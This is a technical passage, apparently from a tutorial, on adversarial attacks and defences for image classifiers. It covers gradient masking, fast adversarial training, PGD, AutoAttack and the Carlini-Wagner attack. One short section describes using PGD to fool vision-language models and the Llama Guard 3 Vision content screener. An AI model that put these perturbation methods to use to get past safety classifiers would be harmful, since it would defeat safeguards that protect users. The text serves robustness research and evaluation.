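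The single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the one trained on single-step examples, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Even 0.13 is far above chance, since two random sign patterns over 268,203 input numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative. The trained network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, which suggests that its resistance did not come from a flat loss.

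Transferred examples gave further evidence of masking. The trained Inception v3 mislabelled 26.6% of the examples computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% of those computed on an ordinary Inception v4. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the opposite pattern, mislabelling 69.6% of its own examples and 43.8% of those from Inception v4. The trained network's examples were also less effective against other networks. Inception v4 mislabelled 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the examples from the ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore weakened the attack itself, because if it had only taught the network to recognise single-step examples, the network's gradient should still have produced perturbations that harmed other networks.

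The table shows how adding the random step affected error rates in Tramèr and colleagues' tests on 10,000 ImageNet test images, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The last column is for an attack that takes two gradient steps and no random step.

| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
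| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on clean pictures, so Step-LL alone adds less than five percentage points. Adding the random step raises the error rate by another 38 percentage points. The random step is more useful than an extra gradient step at the clean picture, so this network's local gradient is a worse guide than a random direction.

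The random step also helped against ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data, although some of the gain might come from the shorter gradient step, since FGSM's full step often overshoots. Examples made with the random step transfer less well, which makes them less useful to black-box attackers. The trained Inception v3 mislabelled 31.4% of those made on Inception v4, compared with 36.3% without the random step.

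Results on MNIST were mostly similar. The random step raised the error of one network trained on FGSM from 4.3% to 40.6%. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture with input dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training, the random step barely changed the error (11.6% without it, 11.1% with it). They suggest that dropout varies the perturbations enough to prevent masking, but dropout helped their other architectures only marginally.

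Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy proposed alongside this attack, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradient. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under any of the transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with a random step still worked about as well as before.

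### Fast adversarial training

R+FGSM reveals gradient masking, but training on it does not reliably prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples for 100 passes through the training set. The network then labelled over 90% of new R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD). The one-pixel picture suggests a possible reason. There, R+FGSM computes the slope only at δ = 0.05 and δ = −0.05, so a network can defeat it with misleading slopes at those two points.

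Wong and colleagues got much better results by changing the random step. Their version shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, takes a sign step of 1.25ε, and clips the total change to stay within ±ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a network trained this way for 12 minutes labelled 46.06% of PGD examples correctly. Training with plain FGSM gave 0.00%. Training on seven-step PGD examples gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes with the same engineering shortcuts.

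They also compared their version with R+FGSM on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and ten training runs for each combination. The last column of the table gives the expected L2 length of the training perturbations as a multiple of ε√*n*, the length for FGSM. These values hold if the start is independent of the gradient's signs and every perturbation stays within the budget.

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy on PGD examples | Relative length |
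|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, size 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 | 0.71 |
| Signs, size 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 | 0.79 |
| Uniform, up to 0.30 | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 | 0.66 |
| Uniform, up to 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 | 0.82 |

The large spread for R+FGSM means that some runs produced a fairly robust network and others failed almost completely. With a uniform start and a full step, the results hardly varied between runs.

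### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training usually fails suddenly. Robustness grows for many epochs and then falls to zero within one or two, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a case on CIFAR-10 at around epoch 23. Accuracy on PGD examples dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy on FGSM examples jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have made the defence appear to improve.

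They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the network had switched from close to the robust solution to the degenerate one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the picture. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Small random changes to the picture then switched many of the filter's ReLUs on or off, which changed the gradient. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual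 filters responsible in deeper networks.

They also proved that, with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, the gradient alignment of such a one-layer network is at least 0.5. Their deep network started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first, because the linear approximation starts out good and only becomes poor as the weights change.

The collapse can also occur in multi-step training. *SORA* (2026) describes it as more common in single-step training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in two-step PGD training only at larger budgets.

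### What does the random step contribute?

Wong and colleagues attributed their success to the variety of the training examples. FGSM and R+FGSM move each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or ε, so a network might learn to be robust only at those values. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, it did tend to find perturbations between these values.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training a network on PGD examples with every pixel's change set to ε or −ε. These examples had as little variety as FGSM's, but the network reached 50.64% accuracy on PGD examples, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety is therefore unnecessary if the training attack is strong enough.

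They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. At ε = 8/255, Wong and colleagues' method produces perturbations about as long, on average, as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with that shorter FGSM step and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy on PGD examples, almost the same as the 45.60% with the random start. Both figures come from training with early stopping, which ends training before a collapse. In their experiments, the random start raised the largest budget at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robustness was zero.

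The MNIST comparison is some evidence against this account, because R+FGSM has shorter perturbations than the uniform start with a full step, yet it did far worse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence. Its method, N-FGSM, draws noise from the range between −2ε and 2ε, adds a full FGSM step, and does not clip the result to the budget. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, the perturbation's expected length is about 1.5 times that of plain FGSM. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's reasoning, this should make a collapse more likely, but N-FGSM avoided collapse even at large budgets.

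De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, applied to the training image before the attack. They found that clipping removes part of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to pure noise. Even without clipping, the noise had to be strong enough to prevent the collapse. The trained network's loss surface looked smooth, much like that of a network trained with GradAlign. GradAlign is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, which penalises low gradient alignment. It makes training about three times slower, whereas N-FGSM takes about as long as FGSM.

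*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start helps a network recover after a collapse begins. Its experiment left out the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. Training with a random start but no PGD batches collapsed after around 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that the random start only postpones the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 on CIFAR-10.

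Shortening the perturbation clearly helps in some settings, but N-FGSM shows that it isn't necessary. The results fit better with the view that the gradient must stay informative throughout the neighbourhood of each image. A short step, strong noise or an explicit penalty on misaligned gradients can each keep it informative, but a weak random start does so only for a while.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

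*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the attack should raise it, as in the one-pixel picture. A few of them appear before the collapse and are an early sign of it. Penalising how they change during training prevents the collapse in the reported experiments.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares what networks have learned before and after catastrophic overfitting, and finds that they almost entirely lose the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens this collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. On this view, the network has overfitted to the FGSM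 perturbation as if it were a trigger.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked FGSM training on CIFAR-10 every 25 to 100 batches instead of every epoch. Over 100 batches, accuracy on ten-step PGD examples fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD had already dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. The images the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

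Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. This is close to the prediction from Tramèr and colleagues' argument that both solutions should have a similar training loss. The result also suggests that no loss barrier separates them, so ordinary training can drift from one to the other and nothing in it reverses the drift.

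The flatness may be partly due to the training setup. Pan used strong label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability of only 0.64. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, while giving every class equal probability yields a loss of 2.30. The loss therefore has little room to vary, even if accuracy changes a great deal.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy on PGD examples made from held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. This does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a stronger single-step method, whose attack starts with random signs of size ε/2, as in R+FGSM, but then takes a full step of ε and clips. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of the four runs with it did, although Pan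 notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods under the same conditions. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
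|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with uniform random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 minutes |
| NuAT, the best single-step method | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is true of plain PGD training, but PGD training with weight averaging still does slightly better. The benchmark also scores the version of each network that did best on held-out pictures during training, so a later collapse doesn't lower the result. This is why plain FGSM can score 37% in the benchmark and 0% in Wong and colleagues' experiment. Choosing the best version requires a strong enough attack. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the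 collapse, while the ten-step attack showed that robustness was disappearing.

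## Attacks that repeat the gradient step

FGSM does badly when the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the loss farther away. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio introduced in 2016, takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Mądry's group proposed a year later for both training and testing robust networks, increases the loss despite its name. It uses the same loop as BIM, but usually starts from a random point within the budget.

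### Two iterations on two pixels

With an L-infinity budget ε and a step size α, each iteration does four things:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its clean value, return it to the nearest value within ε.
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1.

Each step computes *x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ᵗ))), where Π stands for the projection and the clipping. The projection limits the total distance from the clean picture, so the perturbation stays within the budget however many steps the attack takes.

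Suppose a picture has two pixels, the left at 0.50 and the right at 0.30, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06. Changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by 5δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 50δ₂². The slope for the left pixel is always 5. The slope for the right pixel is 4 − 100δ₂, which is positive below δ₂ = 0.04 and negative above it.

- Iteration 1: both slopes are positive at the clean picture, so both pixels brighten by 0.06, to 0.56 and 0.36. The loss has risen by 0.36.
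- Iteration 2: the left pixel brightens again to 0.62, and the projection returns it to its limit, 0.60. The slope for the right pixel is now −2, so that pixel reverses and goes back to 0.30. The loss has risen by 0.50.

FGSM would brighten both pixels by the full 0.10. Its linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.90, but the loss rises by only 0.40, because the right pixel overshoots the peak. (Clipping plays no part here. If the left pixel had started at 0.95, it would have had to stop at 1, halfway to its limit.)

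If the loss were linear in the input, the signs of the gradient would never change. BIM would move every pixel steadily to its limit and end at the same point as FGSM, after several times as much computation. Any advantage BIM has over FGSM therefore comes from the curvature of the loss.

The largest possible rise in the example is 0.58, which occurs when the right pixel is at 0.34. Steps of 0.06 never reach it because the right pixel keeps switching between 0.30 and 0.36. Smaller steps get closer but need more iterations. A common compromise is 20 steps of ε/4, which lets a pixel cross from one limit to the other in eight steps and leaves 12 for changes of direction.

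Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1, the projection multiplies a perturbation of length 1.25 by 0.8.

### Where the pixels end up

An iterative attack leaves a pixel at its limit, as FGSM does, if the loss gradient for that pixel keeps the same sign, but may leave it anywhere between the limits if the sign changes. The perturbation's L2 length can't exceed ε√*n*, the length of an unclipped FGSM perturbation, and is usually smaller. If half the pixels are at their limits and the rest are spread evenly between them, it is 0.82 times as long, or about 5.7 instead of 7.0 on MNIST with ε = 0.25. PGD examples can therefore be closer to the clean images in L2 distance than FGSM examples with the same ε, even though they fool the network more often.

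### Random starts and restarts

A curved loss can have several peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs toward whichever one is uphill from its starting point. Evaluators therefore run PGD several times from different random points and keep the worst result for each picture, so a picture counts as robust only if every run fails. If one run succeeds with probability 0.3, ten independent runs have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of at least one success. But if the gradient is misleading almost everywhere within the budget, each run's chance of success may be close to zero, and restarts won't help.

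Mądry's group found that PGD runs from many starting points ended at similar loss values, and argued from this that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation any gradient-based attack could find. The observation held for the networks they tested but fails for some others, including one described later in this section.

### Do iterative examples transfer?

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in 2016 that iterative examples fooled other networks less often than single-step ones. This may be because repeated steps exploit details of the loss peculiar to the attacked network, while a single coarse step relies on slopes that many networks share.

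Yinpeng Dong and colleagues added momentum to the iterative attack in 2018. Their attack keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum, which smooths out local detail. The resulting examples transferred better than those from either plain iterative or single-step attacks, so repetition itself was evidently not what limited transfer.

Even plain PGD examples can transfer well if the perturbation budget is large. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), CIFAR-10 examples made on a four-layer network cut the accuracy of a six-layer one to 14%. Examples made on the six-layer network reduced the four-layer network's accuracy only to 37%. The L2 budget was 7.0, four times the largest L2 norm possible under a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

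### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on the step size, and a badly chosen one makes a network look robust. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a large step of 2ε and uses momentum. At preset checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, halving the step to 0.03 and resuming from (0.60, 0.36) moves the right pixel to 0.33, and the total rise becomes 0.575, almost the maximum.

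APGD succeeds slightly more often than PGD on well-behaved networks. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Ten APGD runs of 50 steps each succeeded on 0.73% of the pictures where a 500-step PGD run had failed, and the reverse happened on less than 0.03%.

Croce and Hein also combined APGD with other attacks in a fixed set called AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
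- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss built from differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged but can drive the cross-entropy gradient to practically zero. This loss is unaffected, because it divides out the scale.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, which succeeds if it finds a wrong label within ε.
- Square, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone doesn't stop it.

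AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. The user has nothing to tune. Before AutoAttack, the inventors of a defence typically chose the attack that tested it, and could choose a weak one without noticing. Many published defences lost much of their reported accuracy under AutoAttack. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it, which made results from different papers comparable.

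*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 pictures. In the same paper, AutoAttack and a single 50-step PGD run ranked 14 ImageNet classifiers and agreed on 88 of the 91 pairs, although their perturbation budgets differed (4/255 and 8/255). Plain PGD may therefore be enough to rank networks whose gradients are known to be sound. However, these classifiers already had AutoAttack results from RobustBench, so the agreement is weak evidence that PGD would suffice for a new defence that might mask its gradients.

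Wang and colleagues propose a way to compare networks' robustness without an attack, as a first screening before a proper one. They compute one input gradient per picture and check whether the gradient's edges coincide with the picture's, as they tend to in robust networks. With ten unlabelled pictures, this measure matched the PGD ranking on about 84% of pairs of models, averaged over four groups of models, where guessing would give 50%.

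### When a high loss is not an error

APGD in its basic form still maximises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class. With two classes, pushing this probability below one half always changes the predicted label, but with ten, the true class can remain the most likely at any probability above 10%. The loss can therefore reach 2.30 without a misclassification.

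An attack that only maximises the loss can select a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Liu and colleagues give an example with two perturbations of the same picture. The first lowers the probability of the true class to 30.25%, a loss of 1.196, but fails because the strongest wrong class has only 20.24%. The second leaves the true class at 34.74%, a lower loss of 1.057, but succeeds because one wrong class reaches 57.45%.

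Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack published in May 2026, works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages widen the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true one while pushing down the second-largest probability, then the third-largest, and so on. Each stage starts where the previous one ended, and the cycle repeats. On one network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 190 pictures where PGD had failed, and SDM failed on only 20 of those.

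Across four adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, SDM's success rate averaged 54.30%, about 5 points above PGD and 4 above APGD. On the version trained with ordinary PGD, its lead over APGD was only 1.5 points. At larger budgets on CIFAR-10, from 16/255 upwards, APGD did slightly better than SDM, contrary to the paper's claim that SDM does best at every budget.

AutoAttack is a harder comparison because its logit-difference loss already compares the true class with other classes. SDM's success rate was 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's on average, but it used only 15–20% as much computation. SDM therefore looks more like a way to get similar results with less computation than a sign that standard evaluations badly overestimate robustness.

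### The path of an attack

An iterative attack produces a series of intermediate images, and studying them might teach us more than studying only the final one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule recorded 20-step PGD paths for 3,000 correctly classified clothing images from Fashion-MNIST on each of three small networks, one with ordinary training and two with PGD training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

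| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 0.1 | PGD accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. For the two robust networks, the average loss rose slowly and levelled off at values only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves can't be used to distinguish a weakly robust network from a strongly robust one, since the two networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar.

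The same mismatch weakens the claim that the number of steps before failure clearly separates the networks. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% and 89% of correctly classified pictures survive the attack at ε = 0.1, so the difference can only be small.

The result on gradient directions is more reliable. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Attacks on two networks that are about equally robust at this budget can therefore follow very different paths, and an erratic path does not by itself prove gradient masking.

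### Robustness or weaker gradients?

A June 2026 paper by Zou and colleagues tests a training method that makes PGD's path erratic. The method treats classification as a one-step game. Half the time the network draws a label from all labels equally, and otherwise it draws one according to its own probabilities. Training reinforces the label if it is correct. A six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step L2 PGD attack, compared with 5.00% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell by only about two points.

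The table gives accuracies for four versions of the network. "Adversarial" means that training also included FGSM examples.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
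| Square, as part of AutoAttack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| PGD examples from the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

Reinforcement learning alone helps a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the others. (The AutoAttack figures never rise from one part to the next, which suggests running totals. If so, the Square row is the accuracy left after all four parts.)

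The first row shows a failure of the attack. Changing 3,072 pixel values by at most 16/255 each gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 3.48, which fits within an L2 budget of 3.5. When Zou and colleagues ran L-infinity PGD with a budget of 16/255, the reinforcement-trained network kept 4.18% accuracy. Its true accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.5, and so also at 7.0, is therefore at most 4.18%. Yet L2 PGD with a budget of 3.5 left accuracy at 65.52%, so it missed existing adversarial examples for more than 60% of the pictures.

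The paths suggest that this is because consecutive steps partly undid each other on the reinforcement-trained network, like those of the right pixel in the example above. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on that network, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary one. Zou and colleagues also point to smaller gradients, but L2 PGD scales each step to a fixed length, so a small gradient doesn't shorten the step. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning mainly hides adversarial examples from the attack rather than removing them.

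The combination with adversarial training is more promising, because it does better than ordinary adversarial training against every attack in the table. But part of that lead may come from longer training, since reinforcement learning took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100.

### Vision-language models

PGD applies directly to models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker changes the picture to raise the loss on the model's answer and leaves the question unchanged. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran this attack on two open models using 500 questions. At a budget of 8/255, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama 3.2 Vision's fell from 42.8% to 33.0%.

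These drops are small compared with those of undefended classifiers, but the attack was weak. It took between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the budget. Llama's accuracy was higher at 16/255 (36.2%) than at 8/255, which can't happen under an ideal attack. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of the experiment's prompt and image formatting.

Other results that Fox and colleagues review suggest much greater vulnerability. In 2023, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein controlled the captions written by another open model, OpenFlamingo, with changes as small as 1/255. Meta tested its Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens pictures and text for harmful content, and found that PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

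## The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD and its relatives take a budget and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from a chosen wrong label *t* and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to *x* + δ having the label *t* and every value of *x* + δ lying between 0 and 1

Szegedy's group posed this problem in 2013. Carlini and Wagner reconsidered each part of the group's method and chose between the alternatives by experiment. Their attack found adversarial examples much closer to the original inputs, and it defeated defensive distillation, which had resisted earlier attacks.

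### A penalty instead of a constraint

Gradient descent cannot use the condition on the label directly. Almost any tiny change to the picture leaves the label as it was, so there is no slope to follow. The attack replaces the condition with a function *f* that is zero or negative only when the label is *t*. It then minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ)

The constant *c* multiplies the loss, so a larger *c* gives more weight to reaching the target label. In the 2013 version, *c* multiplied the distance instead.

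Suppose *f* starts at 4 and falls by 2 for every unit of distance *d*, until it reaches zero at the class boundary, *d* = 2, and stays there. Before the boundary, the sum is *d*² + *c*(4 − 2*d*). With *c* = 1, it is smallest at *d* = 1, where *f* is still 2 and the attack has failed. With *c* = 2, the minimum is at the boundary. It is also there with *c* = 10, because beyond the boundary *f* stays at zero while *d*² keeps increasing.

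Every *c* from 2 upwards gives the same answer in this example. On a real network, a large *c* can produce a needlessly large perturbation, because the early steps follow the direction in which *f* falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1. It always succeeded with *c* above 1, but the perturbations were larger.

The right value of *c* also differs between pictures. If *f* starts at *f*₀ and falls by *g* per unit of distance, *c* has to be at least 2*f*₀/*g*². This minimum depends on how far behind the target label starts and how steep the network is. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best *c* for MNIST pictures ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

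The attack therefore runs a binary search over *c* for each picture. If a run reaches the target label, the next run uses a smaller *c*; otherwise, it uses a larger one. The smallest *c* that works doesn't always give the smallest perturbation, but Carlini and Wagner found that its perturbation was within 5% of the smallest in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

### A loss on the logits

Write *Z*ᵢ for the logit of class *i* at the altered picture *x*′. The attack uses the loss

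*f*(*x*′) = max(max{*Z*ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*ₜ, −κ)

The inner difference is how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the target class. The loss stops falling once the target class is ahead of every other class by the confidence setting κ.

Suppose a network has three classes and the third is the target. If the logits are (5, 3, 1), the highest non-target logit is 5 and the loss is 5 − 1 = 4. Some steps later, the logits are (2.9, 1, 3). The target now leads by 0.1, so the label has changed and the difference is −0.1. With κ = 0, the loss is 0 and only the distance term still has an effect. With κ = 5, the loss is −0.1 and can fall further, so the attack keeps trying to increase the target's lead to 5.

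Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each case they tried 20 values of *c* and took 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The table shows the results for the tanh method described below. "Easiest" means the wrong label that needed the smallest change.

| Loss | Easiest target: size | Success | Random target: size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
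| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 | 80% | 3.22 | 44% |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 4.54 | 77% | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's shortfall from probability 0.5 | 5.01 | 86% | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits | 1.94 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 1.96 | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

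The sizes are averages over successful attacks only. The gap between probabilities seems to do best on random targets, at 3.22, but it failed on more than half of them, presumably the harder ones. Carlini and Wagner put the difference in quality between the best loss and the worst at a factor of three. They name cross-entropy as the worst, although three other losses failed far more often. (The finished attack has average L2 distances of 1.36 and 1.76 on the same dataset, so the sizes in this table may be squared distances.)

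#### Why cross-entropy did badly

In the two-class model from the first section, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (*p* − 1)*w*, where *p* is the probability of the true class. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, *p* − 1 is almost zero, and so is the gradient. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The size of the factor, 1 − *p*, could account for both numbers, because it is one half at the boundary between two classes and about 2⁻²⁰ when the network is 99.9999% sure of the right answer.

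*c* has to be very large, about 2²⁰, to move the image noticeably from its starting point. Near the boundary, the gradient is about 520,000 times larger, and the same *c* makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term, so no single *c* suits the whole search. The gap between logits avoids this problem because its gradient has no factor that grows in this way. Along a straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

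This explanation fits cross-entropy on the true label. On the target label, the corresponding factor is 1 minus the target's probability, which is close to 1 at the clean picture and doesn't vanish. The paper is unclear about which label it used, since its formula refers to the target and the note below refers to the correct class. The fifth loss in the table did almost as well as the gap between logits. Its printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, but if −log(2*p*ₜ) was intended, where *p*ₜ is the target's probability, this loss is cross-entropy on the target minus a constant. The trouble with cross-entropy may therefore have come largely from the choice of label.

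### Keeping the pixels valid

The simplest way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 is to clip the image after every step, as PGD does, but this interferes with optimisers that use momentum. Another method leaves the pixel variables unconstrained and clips them only inside the loss. A variable can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it don't affect the loss, so gradient descent cannot bring it back.

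The Carlini-Wagner attack instead introduces a new variable *w* for each pixel value and sets

*x*′ = ½(tanh(*w*) + 1)

The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so *x*′ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever *w* is. For example, *w* = 0 gives 0.5 and *w* = 1 gives 0.88. The slope of *x*′ with respect to *w* is 2*x*′(1 − *x*′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. The method therefore slows changes to pixels that are nearly black or white. A pixel that is exactly black or exactly white would need an infinite *w*, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly.

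With the logit gap and random targets, the average perturbation size was 3.47 for the tanh method, 3.41 for clipping after each step, and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss. The tanh method's average was only slightly larger than the smallest, and the method works with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each variable using running averages of its past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

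### The complete L2 attack

Together, these choices give the full objective, which the attack minimises over *w*:

‖½(tanh(*w*) + 1) − *x*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(½(tanh(*w*) + 1))

For one picture and one target label, the attack does the following:

1. Choose a starting value for *c*.
2. Take up to 10,000 Adam steps on *w*.
3. Lower *c* if the run reached the target label, raise it if not, and run the optimisation again.
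4. Keep the closest picture with the target label and round it to 8-bit pixel values.

Like PGD, the attack can start from several random points. It draws them from a ball around the clean image, with a radius equal to the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

With 20 values of *c*, the attack may compute 200,000 gradients for one picture, while FGSM computes one. The later steps usually add little, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. An untargeted version replaces the inner difference in *f* with the true class's lead over the strongest other class. Carlini and Wagner instead attacked every wrong label separately and kept the closest result, which takes longer but is often more accurate.

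### The L0 and L-infinity versions

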